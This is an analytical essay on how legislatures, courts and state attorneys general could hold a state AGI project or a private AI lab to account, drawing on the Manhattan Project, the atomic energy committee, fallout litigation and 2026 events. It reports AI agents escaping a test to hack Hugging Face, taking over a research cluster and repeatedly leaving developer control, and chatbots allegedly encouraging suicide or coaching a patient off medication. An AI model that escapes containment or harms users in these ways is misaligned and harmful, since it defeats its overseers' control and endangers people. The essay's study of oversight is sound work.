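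In a parliamentary system such as Britain's or Australia's, ministers usually sit in parliament and answer questions there, and a government that loses a vote of confidence in the lower house must resign or call an election. Parliament can therefore remove the people in charge of a state project by a simple majority, without proving misconduct. Members seldom want to, because most of those whose votes would be needed belong to the ministers' own party. In Congress, the majority often belongs to the president's opponents, who are keen to ask awkward questions but have no easy way to remove anyone.

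### How secrecy shortened the chain

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the obvious precedent for a state AGI project. General Leslie Groves directed it from September 1942. He answered to a small committee of scientists and officers and, above them, to Secretary of War Henry Stimson and President Roosevelt. The chain of accountability within the executive was short and worked much as it does in the textbook model.

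The project's early money came from emergency funds that Congress had already given the president and from general army budgets. By early 1944 the project needed more than these sources could provide. On 18 February Stimson, the army's chief of staff and the head of wartime research explained the bomb to the speaker, majority leader and minority leader of the House. In June, Stimson told four senators. The leaders agreed to get the money through Congress, and it went into the army's appropriations under vague headings such as "Expediting Production". Almost none of the members who voted for it knew what it was for. The project eventually cost about $2 billion.

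These seven politicians were a forum of a kind, since they could have refused. But they had no experts of their own and could not consult their colleagues or constituents. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator who chaired a committee investigating war contracts, asked about one of the project's plants. Stimson asked him to leave it alone, and he did. Voters then re-elected Roosevelt without knowing that the project existed. Truman received his first full briefing on the bomb on 25 April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president.

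Despite the secrecy, some officials feared being held to account. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the war economy, warned Roosevelt that Congress would investigate relentlessly if so much money produced nothing. That spring Albert Engel, a Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, threatened to object in open debate, and officials took him and four colleagues to see the plants in Tennessee. But the inquiry Byrnes feared was about waste, and no legislator was in a position to ask whether to build the bomb or how to use it.

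Britain's parliamentary system did no better. Clement Attlee and a handful of ministers decided in January 1947 to make an atomic bomb. Parliament heard of it in May 1948, in a brief answer to a question, and the government hid the cost, about £100 million, in the public accounts. Parliament could have brought the government down over the decision, but it could not use that power until its members knew about the decision.

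American law now entitles Congress to more information than it had in 1944. The executive must keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. For the most sensitive matters, however, a president can limit notice of a covert action to eight congressional leaders, and the Pentagon can restrict reports on some secret programmes to the senior members of the defence committees. The number of legislators who could question a state AGI project would therefore depend a good deal on how officials classified it.

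### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

After the war Congress tried to supervise a secret technology without making it public. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the bomb programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the commission. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five of each from the same party. It lasted until 1977.

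The Act obliged the Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities, so members did not have to discover a problem themselves before they could ask about it. This is an unusually strong form of the duty to come forward that Bovens's definition requires. The committee also handled all legislation on atomic energy, whereas the House and Senate normally send bills to separate committees. From 1954 Congress had to authorise the Commission's new plants, on the committee's recommendation, before it could vote money for them, and from 1963 the same applied to the Commission's whole budget.

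Clashing with the joint committee could damage an official's career. In 1959 President Eisenhower nominated Lewis Strauss, a former chairman of the Commission, as commerce secretary. Senator Clinton Anderson, the joint committee's chairman, led the opposition and accused Strauss of withholding information from the committee. The Senate rejected the nomination by 49 votes to 46.

The committee held the Commission to account, but often for moving too slowly. In late 1949 most of the commissioners advised Truman against a rapid effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, urged him to go ahead, and Truman did so in January 1950. The committee also pressed for nuclear submarines and more reactors. It could be critical too, and in 1957 it held public hearings at which scientists argued over the dangers of radioactive fallout. By the 1970s, opponents of nuclear power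 complained that the same few legislators both promoted the industry and supervised it, and Congress abolished the committee.

An equivalent committee for AGI could easily develop the same enthusiasm. At a Senate hearing in December 2026 on the export of AI chips, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, opened by saying that losing the AI race "is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Legislators who think that way would question a project director, but mostly about why the work was not going faster. If voters want speed, this is not a failure of democratic control, but it is more worrying for anyone who wants accountability to prevent accidents.

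### Questioning a private lab

A private lab's principals are its shareholders, so legislators cannot dismiss its managers or cut its budget. They can stop government agencies from buying its products, which would hurt the company mainly if it has many public contracts. Otherwise they can ask questions, compel testimony, embarrass people and pass laws.

In Congress, the power to compel testimony and documents belongs to committees, and in practice to the majority party that runs them. Other members have to request information by letter. They sent many such letters in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

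Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, was the first to write to OpenAI's Sam Altman, telling him that the subcommittee looked forward to working with industry on more secure testing (Ogles, 2026). House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent a less friendly letter on 10 August with 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). The letter, published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, also asked for the agents' logs and called for oversight hearings. The Democrats wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath, but they were in the minority, and Stanciuc noted that only the Republican speaker could make that happen.

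OpenAI answered on 31 August, a week late, and largely referred the Democrats to reports that it and others had already published. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs, and the outside investigators had worked for six days under supervision and examined a limited period. He listed unanswered questions, including how often the company's models had reached the internet without permission, how it had classified the models' risk before the test, and whether it had told any government agency about the incident. He set a new deadline of 15 September but no penalty for missing it.

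Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, was better placed because he chaired a subcommittee. He opened an investigation in September and gave Altman until 1 October to answer 16 questions and produce documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hawley called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that it had redacted important details from its report. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed account, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026).

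Hawley held a hearing on 30 September, the day before Altman's answers were due. Senators from both parties agreed that voluntary promises were not enough (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Chris Painter is the president of METR, a non-profit that studies AI models and had helped to investigate the incident. He asked for more public information about what models can do and when they misbehave. Hawley wanted developers to be liable for faulty products, as other manufacturers are. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

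The case included several of Bovens's elements, since OpenAI explained itself and the politicians questioned it and passed judgement. The duty to answer and the consequences were weak. The company chose which questions to answer, and the soonest consequence legislators could threaten was a law they might not manage to pass. After the November elections, Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast and favours strict regulation, still wanted Congress to make company staff give the full story, under oath, of another OpenAI incident, in which agents took over a research cluster.

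Much of Casar's list would have been unnecessary under the 1946 arrangement, because an agency with a duty to keep a committee currently informed would have had to report each escape when it happened. But Casar, like most legislators, was not on a committee entitled to such reports. He could publish his questions and OpenAI's failure to answer them because no part of the exchange was secret.

### The Nvidia hearings

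Congress can press a company much harder than it pressed OpenAI. Nvidia designs most of the chips that labs use to train their models, and in late 2026 legislators of both parties wanted to know how some of those chips had reached China despite American export rules. They also wanted to ask Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about his undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore. On 12 November the chairmen of three House committees gave Huang until the next evening to agree to an interview or receive a subpoena, according to The Vanguard USA's *House Chairs Set Nov. 13 Deadline for Huang, Nvidia Counsel* (2026).

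Huang appeared on 1 December and answered questions under oath for nearly 12 hours behind closed doors. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that the Republican chairman complained that Huang's most frequent replies were that he did not know or did not recall. Still, legislators learned some things from him that they could not have learned from a letter. Huang admitted that American chips had been diverted to China, which he had earlier denied, and that he had been deleting messages, including those with the president. He maintained that Nvidia obeyed the export laws and that the relationship had not compromised national security.

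Two days later he appeared in public before the Senate Banking Committee for more than three hours. Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator, told him that he did not believe a word he said, and called for the committee to subpoena Nvidia's directors.

Congress could question Huang, but the board decided whether he kept his job, and the president was the politician with the most influence over the board. Huang had resigned in November after press reports about his relationships, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. According to WXXI News, Trump had lobbied for his return, and said afterwards that the directors were easy to convince once the share price began to fall. Huang denies that the president put pressure on the board. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, add that Trump telephoned Huang twice while he was out of office, and that the vice-president offered to have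 officials reassure the directors.

The inquiry also turned to the government, whose officials had enforced, or failed to enforce, the export rules. The Senate committee voted to subpoena the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, if he did not appear on 17 December. WSOC-TV's *Takeaways from a combative Senate hearing for Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* notes that there was no audible dissent, though Lutnick is an ally of the president and Republicans held the majority. Questions about a regulated company tend to lead to the officials who regulate it, and Congress has powers over those officials that it lacks over the company, such as control of their department's budget.

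Private managers may be easier to compel than officials because they cannot claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep some deliberations confidential. In 2024 the Senate voted unanimously to refer the head of Steward Health Care, a hospital chain, for prosecution after he ignored a subpoena, and he left the company within days. This advantage shrinks when a company is close to the White House. Huang testified that White House officials had given him guidance before his interview, including a reminder to be "thoughtful" in his answers.

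Legislatures outside the United States have less power over American projects. In 2018 the British House of Commons repeatedly invited Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, to answer questions about the misuse of personal data, but he sent subordinates. Parliamentarians from nine countries then held a joint hearing in London and left an empty chair for him. Still, a foreign company that wants customers in a country has some reason to cooperate with its parliament, and more than a foreign government has. If the American government ran a project that produced AGI, Australian or British legislators could question their own ministers about it, but could expect no answers from the project's director.

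### The 2026 elections and the bills in Congress

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections. They take over on 3 January 2027 and gain the power to issue subpoenas (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), so some of the legislators who could only write letters in August will be able to send orders. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* lists investigations that members already plan, from Nvidia's exports to Google's dealings with schools.

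Passing laws will be harder. Wiblin puts the Democrats at about 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which blocks a vote by prolonging debate, so the party would need about four Republicans. Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and overriding his veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everybody votes. Even if no Democrat defected, the party would need about 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

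The most drastic proposal comes from Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, gives the numbers of the two companion bills as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, and says that both are still in committee. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), they would do the following:

- permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence, defined as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity;
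- pause the development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules;
- require federal approval before anyone deploys an advanced system;
- punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison.

Landes adds that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, a measure of the computing used.

More modest bills have sponsors from both parties. The Frontier Act would require audits of developers and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's work in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies maintain a way to shut their systems down. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) mentions both bills and described the Sanders plan, before its introduction, as a ban on companies. If the government started its own project,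 a ban that bound only companies would leave that project free to continue.

By early December there was no consensus on which of these ideas could become law, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Legislators had not settled whether federal rules should override state rules, or whether the Senate needed a new committee for AI. Congress faced a similar question about committees in 1946, when it created one for atomic energy. In the second half of 2026 at least five committees and subcommittees questioned OpenAI or Nvidia, each on its own part of the subject. A single committee would develop expertise and could not claim that AI was another committee's responsibility, but it could also come to favour the industry as much as the atomic energy committee did. In a September poll cited in the same report, 64 per cent of Americans thought that AI was developing too fast, so the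 present arrangement is not providing especially good democratic control either.

Congress can still act on AI if the president vetoes a bill. Wiblin suggests attaching AI provisions to bills that a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill, and using confirmation hearings to question nominees for posts that deal with AI. He also thinks some measures are popular enough to survive a veto, such as requiring labs to protect their models from theft by China. These options seem realistic, but most are narrow, and Wiblin doubts that they would slow development enough.

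A bill that did pass would mostly empower somebody other than legislators. Under the Frontier Act, the commerce secretary could halt a lab. Congress would then hold the secretary to account for using that power or failing to use it, much as it is now trying to do over chips. This would bring private labs partly, and indirectly, into the chain of delegation.

### The president's Super Intelligence Force

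On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and is meant to coordinate the federal government's approach, not to regulate companies, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. It has 120 days to produce a report. Its charter reportedly proposes that it examine whether labs should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

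Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-sponsored the Frontier Act, objected that the force lacks a durable strategy backed by congressional authorisation. Her objection has some weight on accountability, because Congress wrote the Atomic Energy Commission's duties into law and could judge its officials by them. The force has only the duties that the president gives it, and he can change or drop them. Congress can still call Clayton to testify, since his intelligence post needed the Senate's consent, and can withhold money from the agencies that take part.

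### The two compared

| | State AGI project | Private lab |
|---|---|---|
| Who must appear | The secretary and senior officials, every year, to ask for money | Nobody as a matter of routine; managers after a subpoena |
| Who can be questioned | Officials, unless the president claims privilege; on secret work, perhaps only by a few legislators | Managers, directors and staff, by any committee whose majority wants to |
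| What they must report unasked | Whatever a statute requires, which for the Atomic Energy Commission was nearly everything | Nothing to Congress, unless a statute requires it |
| What can follow | Less money or none, conditions, a rejected nominee, impeachment; in a parliamentary system, the fall of the government | Bad publicity, prosecution for defying a subpoena, lost contracts, a new law |
| What happens if legislators do nothing | The money runs out | The work continues |

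The last row may matter most. Congress normally has to approve new money for a state project every year, so opponents there only have to block the funding once. Opponents of a private lab have to pass a law, which the president can veto. With the present Congress and president, that difference alone could decide whether elected politicians stop a project.

Congress's control over funding gives it leverage only while the project depends on that money. The Manhattan Project ran for more than a year on funds that officials already had. A state AGI project might depend on Congress even less if it used a company's data centres and capital, or sold what it built. Its director would then have much less reason to care what the appropriations committees thought.

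## What could the courts do?

A court has to deal with any valid lawsuit that reaches it, whereas a congressional committee can ignore a developer for as long as the majority has no interest in it. A judge can order the losing side to pay compensation or change its conduct. In the United States, courts can do much more to a private lab than to the federal government, because the law shields the government from many lawsuits.

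### People harmed by a company's system

Someone injured by a private lab's system can usually sue under state law for negligence, product liability or both. In a negligence claim, the person must show that the company took too little care and that this caused the harm. In a product liability claim, they often need to show only that a defective product caused the harm, even if the company was careful. This helps people who cannot see how a company's engineers work, but it applies only to products, so AI companies argue that a chatbot is not a product.

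Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, rejected that argument at an early stage of the best-known case. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the company had failed to stop him from forming an inappropriate relationship with a chatbot and to respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm. In May 2025 Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

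Garcia and the plaintiffs in four other cases agreed in January 2026 to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google, which now employs the founders (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The parties did not disclose the terms (Gulf News, *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*). A settlement may compensate a family, but it spares the company from defending its conduct at a public trial. Character.AI has since declared bankruptcy (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Bankruptcy usually freezes lawsuits against a company and leaves the people suing it to share whatever remains with its other creditors.

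OpenAI faces a growing number of similar suits, in which plaintiffs must overcome several defences. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI denies this and blames his "misuse" of the product (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*). Victims of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University have sued because the accused gunman had consulted ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October 2026 it asked the court to dismiss three of these suits, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

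The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her medication over about 25 days, and that she died as a result. Their lawyers point to OpenAI's published rules for its models, which forbid reproducing copyrighted text but treat medical advice more flexibly. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the family argues that OpenAI therefore knew how to build a firm limit and chose not to build one for medical advice. If that argument succeeds, what labs publish about their safeguards could help injured people prove negligence.

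OpenAI's main defences are that someone else, either the user or a criminal, made the harmful choice. These would be harder to use after an accident like the Hugging Face hack, which began in OpenAI's own test. But many people affected by a large cyberattack would still recover nothing, because courts generally refuse compensation for purely financial losses. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that lost trade when a gas leak near Los Angeles forced thousands of residents to leave. A court could likewise reject a claim from a shop that closed for a week because an AI system shut down the power grid.

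All these suits follow an injury. On 12 November 2026, four non-profits tried to prevent harm instead, asking a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI division from developing the most dangerous systems until the companies can control them safely. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices, according to Mediafax's *Google, OpenAI și alte trei companii AI, date în judecată*. The suit is unlikely to succeed. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to use that law only if they lost money or property because of the practice, and a judge may be reluctant to decide the future of an industry under a consumer statute.

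### The state attorneys general

A state attorney general can sue on behalf of the public without needing an injured person who is willing to go to court. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, alleging deceptive practices, negligence and eight other wrongs. It wants up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026), and also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. By November, at least eight states were suing over ChatGPT's effects on its users, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

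California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over how it develops its models. He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had strict controls. He calls this unfair competition, and also calls the testing a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the company and the non-profit foundation that appoints its directors.

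Bonta got more information from OpenAI than the congressional Democrats who had written to it in August. OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). But he complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI replied that it had been transparent and that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major lab has found.

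Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, which is trivial for OpenAI. But the court could count every misleading statement instead. California judges counted that way in a case over Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic implants, and made the company pay $302 million. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI surrender any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. An order to change its practices could matter more than any fine, because a judge can punish a company for disobeying it.

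### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California and New York have also passed laws specifically about frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

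New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and here too only the attorney general can sue. People who are harmed when a developer breaks either law therefore have to rely on an ordinary negligence or product liability claim. SB 53 makes one exception, allowing employees to sue if their employer punishes them for reporting a serious danger.

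Outsiders who suspect a breach can only ask the attorney general to act. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) it was confident it had complied. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on the attorney general's resources. Attorney General Bonta plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to the lawyers Hirst and Hossain.

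A $1 million penalty would hardly deter companies that raise tens of billions of dollars. The deadlines and definitions may do more, since they give a court something precise to enforce. But SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is physically injured. No one was hurt at Hugging Face, which may be partly why Bonta's main claims rest on older, vaguer laws.

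### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a charity, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California have power over it that they lack over other large labs. A charity has no shareholders to object when managers neglect its purpose, so the attorney general does so instead. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*.

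Both attorneys general could have gone to court to block OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, and they used this power to bargain. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised the restructuring, they secured 20 concessions, including the directors' duty to consider only the mission on safety matters. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that the non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can stop product releases. The committee's chair and at least one other director of the non-profit had to be off the company's board within a year. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of major governance changes.

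The two attorneys general can ask a court to intervene if OpenAI breaks these promises. Nobody else negotiated them, and outsiders who think OpenAI has broken them have to lobby the two offices. In May 2026, more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta to revisit the agreement because of evidence from a trial between Elon Musk and Altman (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, one of the four non-profits now suing the labs, had already called the non-profit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The attorneys general are a better forum for safety than shareholders are, but they are elected politicians with many other duties, and they can act only on problems they notice.

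### Shareholders in court

Shareholders can sue a company that misled them when it sold its shares. Buyers of newly listed shares do not have to prove that a false statement in the registration documents was deliberate. Anthropic is now exposed to such suits, but its registration statement contains many warnings that its models could misbehave, so a shareholder who loses money when one does will find it hard to argue that the company failed to disclose the risk.

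Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee a serious danger. Boeing's directors settled such a suit over the 737 MAX crashes for $237.5 million, which went to Boeing, not to the passengers' families. In a listed public benefit corporation, investors with 2 per cent of the shares, or shares worth $2 million, can sue over how directors balance profit against the public purpose. At Anthropic's opening price, $2 million would buy about 18,000 shares, a stake that a small pension fund or a rich critic could afford.

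| Basis for the suit | Who can sue | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence or product liability | The injured person or their family | Compensation, and sometimes punitive damages |
| Florida's claims against OpenAI | Florida's attorney general | Up to $10,000 per violation, damages, a change of practice |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | The attorney general; people who lost money or property, but not for penalties | $2,500 per violation from each defendant, repayment, a change of practice |
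| SB 53 | California's attorney general; employees, over retaliation | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | New York's attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Securities and company law | Shareholders | Compensation to investors or to the company |

### What stops a suit against the government

Suppose an agent built by a federal AGI project escapes from a test and shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. If a private lab had built the agent, the family could sue for negligence and let a jury decide. A family suing the federal government faces several obstacles before a judge considers whether anyone was careless.

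Sovereign immunity prevents anyone from suing the government without its consent. Congress gave limited consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which makes the government liable for its employees' negligence roughly as a private employer would be under state law. The family must first file a claim with the agency and give it six months to respond. If they then sue, a judge decides the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages. They must prove negligence, because the Supreme Court held in 1972 that the Act does not cover strict liability, the kind that applies to defective products. Florida is suing Altman personally, but the family generally cannot sue the officials personally for negligence.

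The Act also excludes claims over an official's discretionary decisions, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". Since *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), courts have first asked whether the official had a choice. An official who broke a specific, mandatory rule had none. If there was a choice, courts then ask whether it was the kind that involves weighing social, economic or political aims. If so, the exception protects the government even when the choice was foolish. Kevan Berkovitz, a baby who caught polio from a vaccine, could sue because his family alleged that officials had licensed it without the test data that the rules required.

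In the hospital case, the government would argue that how securely to isolate an agent is a policy choice between safety, cost and speed. It would probably win unless a statute or regulation had specified exactly what the project must do. The family would have a strong case if a rule barred agents from running on any machine connected to the internet, but a rule requiring "appropriate precautions" would barely help them. Congress could therefore do a great deal for future victims by writing precise safety duties for a state project. States cannot regulate federal operations without the clear consent of Congress, so California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would not bind the project.

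If the family gets past the exception, the government may still withhold evidence under the state secrets privilege, which applies when disclosure would endanger national security. The leading case is *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused to show it even to the judge, who then ruled for the widows. The Supreme Court reversed his decision without reading the report. It held that the head of a department must claim the privilege formally, after personally considering the matter, and that a court should accept the claim if it sees a reasonable danger to military secrets. Decades later, after the Air Force declassified the report, a daughter of one of the dead men found it on the internet. It described poor maintenance and revealed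 little about the secret equipment. The families tried to reopen the case, but the courts refused.

The privilege sometimes ends a case altogether, because neither side could argue it without the secret evidence. It can also protect private companies. Five men sued a Boeing subsidiary, saying it had helped to plan the flights on which the CIA took them to foreign prisons, where they were tortured. The government intervened, and in 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the suit by six votes to five. A state AGI project that hired a private lab could therefore extend some of its protection to the lab. Since 1988, companies have also had a defence against claims about the design of military equipment, if they followed precise government specifications and warned the government of the dangers they knew about.

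A plaintiff in federal court must also have standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. The patient's family would meet this requirement, but most people who only feared a state AI system, or suspected that officials were using it on them, would not. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and campaigners who believed the government was intercepting their calls lacked standing because they could not prove it. Months later Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked proof that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Customers of a phone company named in the leak could then show that the programme affected them, and in 2015 an appeals court held that it went beyond what Congress had authorised.

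### Fallout from the Nevada tests

*Allen v. United States* shows how these rules work when a government project harms many people. Between 1951 and 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission exploded about 100 nuclear bombs above ground in Nevada. It usually waited for winds that would carry the fallout away from Las Vegas and Los Angeles, towards small towns in Nevada, Utah and Arizona. Its officials told the residents they were in no danger.

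Ranchers sued first, over thousands of sheep that died in 1953, and lost in 1956. In 1982 the same judge reviewed records that the government had since released and concluded that it had deceived him in the original trial. An appeals court overturned that finding.

Irene Allen and nearly 1,200 others sued the US government in 1979 over about 500 deaths and injuries, mostly from cancer, that they blamed on nuclear fallout. Judge Bruce Jenkins heard 24 of their claims as test cases. Nobody can tell from a tumour what caused it, so he asked whether fallout had been a substantial factor, given how much radiation the person had received and how strongly radiation was linked to that type of cancer. In May 1984 he found the government liable in ten cases and awarded about $2.66 million.

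To reach that result, Jenkins had to find that the discretionary exception did not apply. He accepted that the decision to test bombs in Nevada was a policy choice that no court could judge. But the Commission had also decided to run a safety programme, and in his view its staff had carried it out negligently. They had not measured people's exposure properly, and had not warned them or taught them simple precautions such as staying indoors. He thought the exception did not cover such ordinary carelessness in carrying out a policy.

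A month after Jenkins's ruling, the Supreme Court took a broader view of the exception in a case about aircraft inspections. In 1987 the appeals court relied on that decision to reverse Jenkins, holding that the amount of monitoring and warning was itself a policy choice and that the residents had not identified any specific rule the staff had broken. Judge Monroe McKay reluctantly agreed, and remarked that the old doctrine that the king can do no wrong still applied to the federal government. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

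The appeals court held that it had no power to decide whether the government had been careful, which left the matter to Congress. In the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, Congress apologised to the victims and offered $50,000 to people who had lived in certain counties during the tests and later developed one of the listed cancers. The ten successful claims before Jenkins had averaged about $266,000, but claimants under the Act did not have to prove that fallout had caused their illness. The programme paid more than $2.6 billion to them and to others, such as uranium miners. Congress let it lapse in 2024, then revived it a year later and raised the residents' payment to $100,000.

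### What somebody harmed by a state AI system could expect

Whether the courts could compensate a victim's family depends on the kind of mistake. If software in a veterans' hospital gave a patient the wrong dose because a technician had installed it badly, the family could probably recover under the Federal Tort Claims Act, because the mistake involved no policy decision. If the harm came from a decision about how to build or test a powerful system, the family would probably lose, as the Nevada residents did. Soldiers would have even less chance, because the Supreme Court has barred them since 1950 from suing the government over injuries connected with their service.

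Such people would then have to ask Congress, which can be generous but has no obligation to pay and is often slow. Congress did not compensate the Nevada residents until nearly 40 years after the first test. Victims of a 1947 explosion of government fertiliser in Texas City also lost in the Supreme Court, and Congress compensated them eight years after the disaster. But the government would not go bankrupt, so after a catastrophe caused by a state project, a fund voted by Congress might pay far more people than a suit against a ruined company.

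Congress could also settle the question in advance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the Department of Energy promises to cover its nuclear contractors' liability for accidents, up to a limit. A similar law for a state AGI project could help victims get compensation without a long fight over immunity. It would do less for accountability, because the government could compensate them without anyone having to explain the accident.

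### Unlawful decisions and hidden documents

Courts have some powers over a government that they lack over a company. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, anyone harmed by an agency's final decision can ask a judge to set it aside if it breaks the law or has no reasonable basis. The Constitution also restrains governments but, with few exceptions, not private companies. If a state AGI project searched people's messages without warrants, a judge could order it to stop on constitutional grounds. A company that searched its customers' messages would be bound only by statutes and its contracts. Judges can also act quickly against a government. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful within two months. These powers may matter more for AGI than compensation, because a judge can use them before anybody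 is hurt. But a plaintiff needs standing and some evidence of what the government is doing, and both are hard to get when the project is secret.

Lawsuits would probably expose a private AI developer's records more readily than those of a state project. Anyone who sues a company can demand its emails and test results and question its staff under oath, although judges often keep trade secrets from the public and most cases settle before trial. Without a lawsuit, the public has no general right to see a company's records, and companies resist laws that require disclosure. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, sued California over a law that requires developers to reveal their training data, which the company says are trade secrets (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information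 Act and sue if it refuses, but the agency may withhold properly classified records, and judges seldom overrule it on classification. A state AGI project would probably classify most of what a victim needed to see. The public would then have to wait for declassification or a leak, whereas a private lab's internal messages could come out at a trial within a few years.

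## Which auditors, inspectors and regulators could look inside?

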